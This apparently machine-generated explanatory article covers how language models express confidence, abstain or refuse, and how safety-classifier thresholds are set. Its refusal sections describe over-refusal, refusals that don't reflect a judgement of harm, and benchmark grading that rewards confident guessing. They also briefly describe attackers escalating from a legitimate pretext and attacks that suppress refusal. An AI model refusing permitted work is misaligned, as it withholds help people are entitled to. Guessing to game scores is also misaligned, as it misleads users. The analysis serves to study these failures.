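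In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) studied seven models, including pairs with and without reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out long working before it answers. They found that this training alone did not make the wording more faithful, and that prompts that had helped ordinary models mostly did not help reasoning models.

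They also found that the result depends on how the model's confidence is measured. When QwQ-32B worked through a set of hard expert questions, the decisiveness of its steps averaged 0.55. Its average confidence in the same steps was 0.61 according to token probabilities, 0.70 according to repeated sampling and 0.82 according to a method that also used the network's internal states. Compared with these estimates, the wording ranged from slightly to far too cautious. All four figures were far above the accuracy of the final answers, which was 11 percent.

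Gani and colleagues report average faithfulness scores between 0.66 and 0.78 for two of the models. Their version of the measure covers only the range of confidence that a model actually uses, so comparing these scores with 0.5 can be misleading. If that range is 0.6 to 0.9, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.75.

### The round-trip test

A model might misuse probability words because it doesn't associate them with the right numbers. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested this in August 2026 with 19 models and 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They asked each model ten times what number each expression meant. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people, and their averages for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly matched the human ones. The largest difference was for "possible", which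 averaged about 51 percent for the models and 37 percent for people.

The models gave the other expressions somewhat higher probabilities than people do. A patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may therefore infer a lower risk than the model associates with the word. The gap was about two points larger for negative expressions than for positive ones, but the evidence for that difference is weak. The models' probabilities for opposite expressions also came closer to adding up to 100. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 96, compared with 85 for people.

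Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers more stable, but not always more sensible. In one trial, gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a probability of 1 percent because it had estimated how often the prompt's text would occur in ordinary writing.

Petridis and colleagues then tested whether a number could survive being turned into a word and back:

1. They gave the model a random whole number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase describing that probability.
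2. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked what number it represented.
3. They took the absolute difference between the two numbers as the error.

If a model turns 43 into "somewhat unlikely" and then turns that phrase into 35, the error is 8. Each model made 150 of these round trips, starting from 26 different numbers.

The average error should be compared with two baselines. The first is the error of a model that ignores the starting number and always ends at 50. That error is 25, because numbers spread evenly from 0 to 100 are on average 25 away from 50. The second is the floor, the lowest average error possible with a limited vocabulary. A model that returns only *k* distinct numbers does best if it divides the scale into *k* equal bands and returns the middle of the band that contains the starting number. Each band is 100/*k* wide, and the numbers in it are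 on average a quarter of that width from the middle, so the floor is 25/*k*.

The last column of the table inverts this formula by dividing 25 by the model's error. The result is the number of evenly spaced, perfectly consistent values that would give the same error.

| Model | Distinct values returned | Floor | Average error | Equivalent number of perfect values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 | 5.6 |
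| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.78 | 5.02 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19 | 1.32 | 5.19 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 | 1.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 | 0.9 |

With 15 values, GPT-5.5 could not have had an average error below 1.67 points, and the other 2.82 points come from how it uses those values. Claude Opus 4.5 has the same minimum, so vocabulary size does not explain its larger error. GPT-5.1 returned more than twice as many values as GPT-5.4 and did slightly worse. Extra words would hardly help Mistral-7B, which did worse than a model that always answers 50. Petridis and colleagues could not distinguish its results from chance.

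Badly spaced values can also push a model's error above the floor, even if the model uses them consistently. Suppose a model uses only 1, 5, 50, 95 and 99 percent and always picks the nearest. Its average error is 10.2, twice the floor for five values, because none of its values is near 25 or 75 percent. The floor can make an erratic model's vocabulary look better than it is, because random answers add to the count of distinct values. The largest count was 23, from gpt-oss-20b, which had an average error of 8.27.

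The leading models, then, use probability words roughly correctly when someone supplies the number. In an ordinary answer nobody supplies one, so a low round-trip error doesn't show that "likely" in that answer reflects the model's confidence.

### Word tables fitted to a model

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested whether answers with more confident wording were more often right. Drawing on studies of human readers, they compiled a table that gives each of 115 phrases a value, such as 0.853 for "very likely" and 0.655 for "likely". They prompted models to include such phrases in their answers and scored each answer by the average value of its phrases.

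In seven of the first eight combinations of model and dataset they tried, these scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The exception was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its discrimination was 0.41, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so its wrong answers tended to sound more confident than its right ones.

Their method, VOCAL, replaces the human values with values fitted to the model's own record:

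1. Collect the model's answers to a few hundred questions, and note the phrases in each answer and whether it was right.
2. Give every phrase an adjustable value between 0 and 1, and let an answer's confidence *c* be the average value of its phrases.
3. Charge a penalty of −ln *c* for each right answer and −ln(1 − *c*) for each wrong one, and adjust the values until the average penalty is as low as possible.
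4. Add a small penalty when similar phrases have different values, which steadies the values of rare phrases.
5. Fix the table and use it to score new answers.

If every answer contained a single phrase, steps 1 to 3 would assign each phrase a value equal to the share of answers containing it that were right. VOCAL is therefore a form of recalibration applied to words instead of numbers. Once the table exists, scoring an answer requires neither repeated sampling nor access to token probabilities.

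On GSM8K, the fitted table raised GPT-4o's discrimination from 0.41 to about 0.6, but simply reversing the order of the human table would have raised it about as much, to 0.59. The method did better on SciQ, a set of science questions, where GPT-4o's discrimination was 0.70 with the fitted table, compared with 0.66 for a score based on the token probabilities of a single answer.

The paper's title comes from GPT-4o's fitted values on SciQ, which were 0.355 for "very likely" and 0.000 for "likely". These values come from one dataset and are not general translations of GPT-4o's vocabulary. If a phrase occurs in only two answers and both are wrong, its fitted value will be close to zero, and Duan and colleagues warn that the values of rare phrases are unstable. Seven other phrases in the table, including "because" and "can", have exactly the same value as "very likely", which would be unlikely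 if the data had determined each one separately. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical questions, "likely" had a fitted value of 0.997 and "highly likely" had one of 0.008.

GPT-4o is also an old model, and its successors may use these words differently. Its average error in the round-trip test was only 7.05, so it understood such phrases reasonably well when asked about them directly, but a model can define a phrase well and still use it poorly in its answers. Anyone who wants a table like this for a current model would need to fit it on the intended task, with enough examples of each phrase, and check it on new questions.

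### Other people's hedges and other programs' forecasts

Models also have to read hedges, for example when they summarise a doctor's letter. Petridis and colleagues describe experiments from 2024 by Catarina Belem, Markelle Kelly and others, in which models estimated how confident a speaker was in a statement. The models' numbers were broadly similar to people's, but they gave the same hedge a higher number when they judged the statement true than when they judged it false. People show this bias too, but it was much larger in the models.

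Suppose a colleague calls two claims "likely", and the model assigns a high probability to one and a low probability to the other. An accurate summary would report that the colleague was equally confident in both, but the model's summary would not. If a program then combined the reported confidence with the model's own estimate, it would count that estimate twice. The bias could also affect research on faithfulness, which relies on language models to judge how certain a text sounds. Eikema and colleagues compared their judge's ratings with human labels on 100 answers and found a rank correlation of 0.92. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a bias on claims to which the judge assigns a low probability.

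A model may also have to put another program's forecast into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, July 2026) tested nine models on this task. Each forecast was a set of 100 probabilities, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12 for a flood, scattered around a central value. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. The study's "calibration" score measures whether stronger phrases went with higher values, and deducts points for phrases the model never used. It doesn't compare the phrases with how often events happen.

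GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for certainty. The models did no better when they were given the central value and a measure of the forecast's firmness instead of having to work these out. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models have difficulty choosing the words.

The low certainty scores are partly due to the test. For a central value of 55 percent, the standard deviation of the forecasts ranged only from 1.6 to about 7 points, so calling them all "somewhat certain" is unhelpful but hardly false. When the researchers ranked the forecasts by variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, which is still poor for anyone who wants to follow Lewis's advice and report how firm an estimate is.

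### Teaching models to hedge

The easiest remedy is to ask the model to hedge when it is uncertain. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested this on short factual questions in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* With Claude Sonnet 4, the request raised the discrimination of the wording from 0.62 to 0.82 and cut the average gap between expressed confidence and accuracy from 0.54 to 0.20. With GPT-5, discrimination rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. Some models evidently have useful information about their own reliability that their default wording omits, but a prompt doesn't always bring it out. When Liu and Cohan prompted four models to attend to their own uncertainty, the values of the models' hedges bunched together even more.

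Eikema and colleagues change the model itself, with a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They sample ten answers to each of several thousand questions and measure what fraction of the other nine are compatible with each answer. They look up the hedge for that level of agreement in a table of nine, and a second model adds it to the answer. If six of the nine other answers are compatible with "Woody Allen", the agreement is 0.67 and the training example becomes "It is likely that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*". They then train the original model on these rewritten answers, without needing to know which answers are right.

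For OLMo2 13B, an open model, this raised faithfulness on a set of trivia questions from 0.52 to 0.78, while a prompt asking for hedges reached only 0.58. Faithfulness also rose on two other sets of questions. Accuracy fell from 23.6 to 21.9 percent. A version that produced numbers instead of phrases scored 0.81, so using nine phrases accounts for little of the remaining gap.

The method restores the link between the wording and how often the model's samples agree, but it can't correct confident errors. If all ten samples name the same wrong director, the model learns to call that answer "certain". Some of its phrases are also likely to mislead readers. The table assigns "impossible" to any agreement of up to 0.10, and the tuned model marked more than half of its answers on the trivia test "impossible" or "almost impossible". A reader would take either phrase to mean the answer is false,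 when it may be the best of many weak guesses.

### Turning the words back into numbers

Developers who can't retrain a model can still convert its wording into a confidence score. Tao and colleagues had people rate the confidence of 10,000 sentences written by language models, on a scale from 0 to 100, and trained a small program to predict the ratings. Its mean squared error was 51, compared with 183 for the best prompt they tried with GPT-5, or typical errors of about 7 and 14 points. But they had first discarded ratings far from the average for each level of confidence, keeping only 12,762 of 50,000. The program therefore predicts a consensus that leaves out much of the disagreement between readers.

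This program estimates what probability a typical reader will take a phrase to mean, whereas VOCAL estimates how often answers with that phrase are right. Comparing the two would show a developer which phrases mislead. If readers take a phrase to mean 85 percent and the answers that contain it are right 60 percent of the time, the interface could show "60%" instead. But if a model uses the same phrase at different levels of confidence, converting the phrase to a number cannot recover the difference.

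### Training the stated number

Another approach is to have the model state a percentage and reward it for accuracy, but the choice of reward matters. Suppose an answer has a 70 percent chance of being right and the model states a confidence of *q*. If the penalty is the absolute gap between *q* and the outcome (1 or 0), the expected penalty is

0.7(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q* = 0.7 − 0.4*q*,

which is smallest when *q* is 1. Training on this penalty would teach the model to state 100 percent. With the squared gap, the expected penalty is 0.21 + (0.7 − *q*)², which is smallest at the true value of 0.7. This is why the reward should be a proper score, such as the Brier score.

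Under a Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0 percent confidence. Adding one point for a right answer removes this incentive. If the model states the true probability *p* that its answer is right, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

The clearest result is from Turtel and colleagues' forecasting experiment, where training on the logarithmic score cut the average calibration gap by more than half. Ulmer and colleagues list several related methods for question answering. Some reward a model when its confidence matches its correctness, and another trains a "speaker" model on whether a "listener" model accepts its answers and whether those answers are right.

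Because this kind of training uses the truth as its target, it can lower a model's confidence in a misconception that the model repeats every time, which Faithful Uncertainty Tuning cannot do. It requires many questions with known answers, and the improvement may not carry over to subjects those questions don't cover. The model also may not act on its confidence estimate, even when that estimate is more accurate.

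Developers could use the same reward to train a model's choice of words. If each word has a fixed value *v*, the model does best by choosing the word whose value is closest to *p*. Even with the best choice, the rounding loss of (*p* − *v*)² would remain.

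## When a model answers, abstains or refuses

Suppose someone asks a chatbot "How much insulin is too much?" and it replies "I can't help with that". The model may not know, because the answer depends on the patient. It may have taken the question as a sign that someone plans harm. Or the question may be too vague, since the user could be a diabetic checking a dose, a vet treating a cat or a novelist.

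Each possible reason calls for a different next step.

| Reason for declining | What the user could do | What an overseer could do |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know | Look it up, ask an expert, or ask for a best guess with a probability | Give the model better sources, or check whether it abstains too readily |
| The request looks harmful | Explain the purpose, or go to someone who can verify it | Review the judgement, and look for a pattern in the user's other requests |
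| The request is ambiguous | Add the missing detail | Train the model to ask |

A user who isn't told why a model declined a request will probably reword it and try again. This works if the request was ambiguous but wastes time if the model doesn't know the answer. If the request looked harmful, rewording it may make an innocent user look more suspicious, because attackers do the same. Without the reasons, developers who see the share of declined requests rise from 5 to 8 percent also can't tell whether to work on the model's knowledge, its safety training or its handling of vague questions.

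### When to abstain

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and three colleagues proposed telling models exactly how much a wrong answer costs. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold stated with the question. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

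This is above 0 when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. This is the same break-even rule, with answering as the action.

At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). An answer with a 0.70 chance of being right has an expected score of 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20, so the model should abstain.

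Suppose the user's own break-even probability is 0.60, which corresponds to a penalty of 1.5. The same answer, at 0.70, is worth 0.70 − 0.30 × 1.5 = 0.25 to this user, but the model withholds it. A user with a break-even probability of 0.90 has the opposite problem, because the model gives answers at 0.80, and relying on one is worth 0.80 − 0.20 × 9 = −1.00 to that user. Showing each answer with its probability would let the first user rely on the answer at 0.70 and the second ignore answers below 0.90.

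That argument assumes that users act on the probability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), that some people disregard low-confidence warnings, and that withholding a doubtful answer may be better for them.

Abstaining can also have a cost of its own, for example if the user then has to contact customer support. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, include this cost in the rule. If a wrong answer costs *L* and an unnecessary abstention costs *C*, the model should answer when

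*p* ≥ (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*).

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer and no penalty for abstaining, the threshold is 0.75, as before. If abstaining loses 1 point, the threshold falls to 0.50, and the model should give the answer it had 0.70 confidence in.

### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Abstaining earns nothing, so guessing scores better on average, however small the chance of being right. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 attempts, and over thousands of such questions it will outscore a model that abstains. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

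These scores influence which models and training methods developers choose. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is the better model by accuracy alone, but it made nearly four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 percent right and o4-mini 20.2 percent, so the original difference came from GPT-5-mini's abstentions. Assuming GPT-5-mini's other answers stayed the same, only about 9 percent of its extra guesses were right, so most users would have lost little by not seeing them.

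The same experiment shows how accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but cut accuracy, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5. When the question stated a rule equivalent to losing a point for each error, the safeguard raised every model's score, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30.

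### Whether models respond to the stakes

Stating a penalty helps only if it changes what the model does. In January 2026, Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* with a framework called RiskEval. They told ten models that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the trial. A model should answer only if its confidence is above 9 percent at the smallest penalty and above 99 percent at the largest. The models also stated their confidence in each answer. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K.

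Despite the penalty, models kept answering nearly every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer had a negligible effect.

Wang and colleagues then applied the abstention rule outside the model, discarding any answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. The table shows some results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more. Scores are points divided by one plus the penalty, and a model that never answered would score 0.

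| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own choices | Score with the rule applied from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking mode | 0.761 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.772 | −0.842 | −0.185 |

The rule raised every model's score, so stated confidence contained information that the models had not used. GPT-5-mini made the choice the rule prescribed for its stated confidence only 26 percent of the time. Even with the rule, no model's score reached 0, the score for always abstaining, so users would have done better with no answers to these questions. Much of the remaining loss came from overconfidence, which no abstention rule can fix. Across all penalties, the average gap between Gemini 3 Flash's confidence and its accuracy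 was 0.51 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 0.06 on GPQA Diamond.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not base its decisions on the confidence it states. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a closer connection between confidence and decisions in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. With no instructed threshold, the model was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 67.5 percent. When the researchers gave it a threshold, its decisions changed accordingly, but it gave its own confidence about one and a half times as much weight as the instruction.

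The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, though not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored worse than they would have by never answering. These models were more capable than most of those in RiskEval and were given different questions, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

A model may also abstain because of how a prompt is worded, whatever the stakes. Moon (November 2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effects of wording and stakes in 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20 percent of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. A developer who saw only the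 jump from 20 to 91 percent might conclude that the models had become sensitive to risk.

Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, by asking each model for the probability that its answer was true, recalibrating these probabilities and keeping only the answers above the threshold. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 kept 46, 17 and 4 percent of the answers, and 71, 82 and 89 percent of those kept were right. The recalibration didn't always carry over to new questions. When Moon fitted it on one trivia dataset and applied it to another at a threshold of 0.75, the result was worse than never answering.

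Training one of these models to follow stated thresholds had mixed results. After training at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, it answered 31 percent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 percent at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Training at four thresholds fixed this. But after either kind of training, also asking the model to reply in a few words made it answer more than 90 percent of questions at a threshold of 0.75.

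Lei and colleagues found that better problem-solving doesn't reliably lead to better decisions about when to answer. They gave 20 models 15,000 questions, half of which had missing information or false premises and so shouldn't have been answered directly. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75 percent of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 62 percent for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But GPT-5.6 Sol declined only 62 percent of the others, while Gemini declined 92 percent and had a higher overall score once errors were weighted by their consequences. Turning on thinking mode in four models made them better at the answerable questions and worse at declining the rest.

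The even split between answerable and unanswerable questions in this test favours cautious models, because real users probably ask a smaller share of unanswerable ones. The test also counts an abstention, a clarifying question and a correction of a false premise as the same action, though users would find them very different.

### How a judgement of harm becomes a refusal

A safety refusal has its own break-even probability. Suppose that helping a malicious user does 49 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one. The model should then refuse if the chance of malice is above 1/50, or 2 percent. It will refuse a request with a 3 percent chance of malice in the same words as one with a 99 percent chance, although 97 out of 100 people making the first request are legitimate users.

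The harm an answer could do depends on whether the user is malicious, how bad the outcome could be and how much the answer would contribute to it. Traditional safety training reduces all of this to a choice between complying and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how fragile this can be. They asked OpenAI's o3 for the electrical details needed to ignite a pyrotechnic compound from a distance, using two wordings that sought the same dangerous information. The model answered in full when the question read like an engineering problem, but replied "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

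A refusal isn't a reliable sign that the model has classified a request as harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction in models' activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. They tested each by *steering* the models, which means shifting the activations along a chosen direction while the model runs. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make models interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the models' judgement of whether the instruction was harmful.

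This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the activations instead of only observing them. Zhao and colleagues also found that a model may internally represent an instruction as harmless and still refuse it. An overseer with access to the activations could in principle distinguish these refusals from those based on a judgement of harm, but an overseer who sees only the text could not. *HARC* (2026) reports that attacks can suppress both directions before a model starts writing, and proposes training that ties them together. If this training works, refusals should also become better evidence of what the model has detected.

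Refusing harmless requests is called *over-refusal*. Even at a low rate, over-refusal can account for most refusals, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, and a model refuses 95 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. It will refuse 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so 91 percent of its refusals will be mistakes.

An over-refusal rate is meaningful only if readers know which requests count as harmless. Everyday questions will produce a much lower rate than harmless questions chosen because they resemble dangerous ones. The rate also depends on how requests are labelled. Yuan and colleagues say their program for classifying users' intent leaned towards caution and labelled some ambiguous requests malicious. Refusing such a request would look like a success even if the user had a legitimate purpose.

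### Partial answers and safe completions

A model can often respond to a moderate risk by giving less detail. OpenAI introduced a training method for this, called *safe completions*, with GPT-5 in August 2025. The model learns to give a full answer, general guidance that leaves out dangerous details, or a polite refusal with a reason and safer alternatives.

During reinforcement learning, one program scores the reply's safety and another scores its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. For example, a full answer to a risky question might score 0.2 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.18. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.10. General guidance might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.60, so the model learns to give general guidance.

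Multiplying the scores also allows some helpfulness to compensate for risk. If the full answer's safety score were 0.7, its reward would be 0.63, higher than that of the completely safe guidance. Only a safety score of 0, which OpenAI assigns to severe or definite violations, rules out a reward. The method therefore depends on accurate safety scores in the middle of the range.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. In a controlled comparison, two models differed only in their safety training. The one trained on safe completions was safer on *dual-use* requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe replies to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. The scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score and gives credit for safety advice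 and harmless alternatives, so the higher score doesn't mean that the model helped people carry out malicious plans.

Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared the same two models on requests about illicit behaviour. They rated 90 percent of the replies from the model trained on safe completions as safe, and 87 percent of the replies from the other model. They found the safe-completion model's replies more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent.

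When the newer approach failed, its failures also tended to be less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe replies had a moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's. These two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the method can't explain the whole difference, but the controlled comparison showed a similar shift towards milder failures.

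Partial answers can create a new ambiguity, however, because a user who gets only generalities in reply to a chemistry question can't tell whether the model lacks the details or is withholding them. GPT-5 avoided this in its reply to the pyrotechnics question by specifying which details it would not provide and why. It then pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier.

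### Giving a reason or asking a question

A model can explain why it declines a request without becoming more permissive. *ALTSTEER* (2026) makes a model's refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests it refuses. "I don't know this drug" and "I don't give doses that could be used to hurt someone" both withhold the answer, but they lead the user to different next steps. The stated reason has to match what caused the refusal, however. A model that refuses a request it represents as harmless may give a plausible explanation unrelated to the cause.

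When a request could mean two things, asking a clarifying question can be much better than abstaining. Suppose one meaning has a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4, and the model answers correctly 95 percent of the time once it knows which is meant. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, answering the more probable version has an expected score of 0.57 − 0.43 × 3 = −0.72. Asking first raises the expected score to 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80, minus some allowance for the user's extra time and effort. If both answers are short and harmless, the model can give both and say which meaning each one addresses.

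OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the Kalai paper, says the company's guidelines prefer asking for clarification to giving confident information that may be wrong. Right-or-wrong tests give no credit for asking, so they discourage clarifying questions too. Such questions are less useful for detecting malice, because an attacker can lie about the purpose of a request.

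### The case for firm refusal

For the gravest harms, reducing a graded judgement to a refusal may lose almost nothing. If helping one attacker would do a million times as much harm as turning away one legitimate user, the model should refuse whenever the chance of malice exceeds about one in a million. It should therefore refuse whether the chance is 0.1 percent or 60 percent. A model's estimates near such a low threshold are also hard to trust, because checking them would take millions of cases.

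Partial answers are riskier here too, because they give attackers more information than a firm refusal does. Yuan and colleagues describe attackers who begin with a legitimate pretext, such as coursework, and gradually move from general discussion to materials and quantities. Replies that become slightly less detailed as the risk rises would help these attackers find the limit, just as exact classifier scores would. Several harmless-looking pieces might also combine into something dangerous.

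Refusing a whole category of requests mainly hinders legitimate researchers, so the category has to be narrow. Yuan and colleagues give "never answer virology requests" as an example of an overly conservative rule. A better rule would cover instructions that materially help someone cause mass harm and allow other questions about the subject. OpenAI's policy also tells the model to refuse when a user states a clear intention to do harm, even if the information is general enough that the model would otherwise provide it.

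A model can refuse firmly and still name the category of request it is refusing. If it says "I don't give instructions for making viruses more dangerous," a researcher knows that adding context won't help, but doesn't learn how close the request was to the threshold.

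## How a safety classifier's score becomes a verdict

A chatbot's refusal can also come from a separate classifier that screens users' messages, the model's replies or both. The classifier scores a text, and if the score reaches a threshold, software raises a flag that triggers an action. The action is often to block the text, but it can be milder. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a case in which the company adds instructions to Claude's prompt to steer the reply when a user appears to be generating spam or malware.

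Many of these classifiers are *guard models*, language models that developers have trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, explain how to get a score from one. Before the model writes its first token, it computes a raw number *z* for each possible token. The score compares the two that matter:

*p* = exp(*z*ᵤₙₛₐfₑ) / [exp(*z*ₛₐfₑ) + exp(*z*ᵤₙₛₐfₑ)].

If the raw number for "unsafe" is 0.4 higher than the one for "safe", the score is 0.60. Wang and Li's system has preset thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. It flags a text scoring 0.60 if the threshold is 0.3 or 0.5 and passes it if the threshold is 0.7.

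### What a flag means when harm is rare

The *true positive rate*, or recall, is the share of harmful texts that a classifier flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless texts that it flags. As with refusals, most flags can be mistakes even when the false positive rate is low.

If a classifier with a true positive rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent screens 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, it flags 900 harmful messages and 9,990 harmless ones. Only about 8 percent of its flags are correct. Its "safe" verdicts are far more reliable, since only 100 of the 989,110 messages that pass are harmful.

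The 10,890 flagged messages all look the same to anyone who sees only the flag, but their scores may separate them well:

| Score | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 500 | 55% |
| Just above the threshold | 300 | 9,490 | 3% |
| All flagged messages | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

If the company's staff have time to review 1,100 messages, they can choose the ones with the highest scores and find 600 that are harmful. If they have only the flags, they have to pick flagged messages at random and will find about 91. Choosing by score works if harmful messages tend to score higher than harmless ones (discrimination), even if the scores don't match the actual probability of harm (calibration).

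### Choosing the threshold

The scores also help when software blocks messages without human review. Suppose that letting a harmful message through is 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. By the break-even rule, the software should block a message if the chance that it is harmful is above 1/21, or 4.8 percent. An operator who sees only flags, 8 percent of which are correct, will therefore block every flagged message. If blocking a harmless message counts as 1 unit of harm, blocking 9,990 of them and missing 100 harmful ones adds up to 9,990 + 100 × 20 = 11,990 units. Blocking only the high-scoring messages blocks 500 harmless messages and misses 400 harmful ones, for a total of 500 + 400 × 20 = 8,500 units. Only 3 percent of messages just above the flagging threshold are harmful, so the threshold was too low for this operator.

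If the score were a calibrated probability, the operator could set the threshold at 0.048 and stop there. With an uncalibrated score, the operator can label a sample of messages near the threshold and lower the threshold only if more than 4.8 percent of the newly flagged messages would be harmful. In terms of the two rates, lowering the threshold is worthwhile if

(increase in true positive rate) / (increase in false positive rate) > (*a*/*b*) × (1 − *π*)/*π*,

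where *a* is the cost of flagging a harmless message, *b* is the cost of missing a harmful one and *π* is the share of messages that are harmful. The right-hand side here is 999/20, or about 50. Each additional percentage point of false positives would therefore have to bring 50 points of true positives. The messages just above the threshold bring only about 32.

### The customary threshold of 0.5

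Developers often set the threshold at 0.5 without any such calculation. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested this habit in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, using 21,640 prompts and replies in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. They measured performance with F1, the harmonic mean of recall and *precision* (the share of flags that are correct), which is high only if both are high. For two guard models, Google's ShieldGemma 9B and Meta's LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. Changing the threshold made little difference for a third model, Gemma-3-it 27B, which hadn't been trained as a guard and tended to flag too much at every setting.

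A bad threshold can make a classifier look much worse than it is. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guard models on six datasets. On one set of replies, ShieldGemma 2B scored 0.91 out of 1 on a measure of how well it ranked harmful replies above harmless ones across all thresholds. But at a threshold of 0.5, its F1 score was only 0.26, presumably because most of the harmful replies scored below 0.5. Lek and colleagues used 0.5 for every model because developers often don't know how common harmful texts will be and so can't tune the threshold. That makes 0.5 reasonable for comparing models, but an operator with some labelled traffic can choose a better threshold.

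The result at 0.1 doesn't mean operators should switch to that threshold either, because F1 depends heavily on the share of texts that are harmful. The classifier in the million-message example has an F1 of 0.94 on a test where half the messages are harmful, but 0.15 on its actual traffic, with the same true and false positive rates. A threshold that gives the best F1 on a balanced test will usually be too low for traffic in which harm is rare, unless missing a harmful message has very serious consequences.

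### One score for several policies

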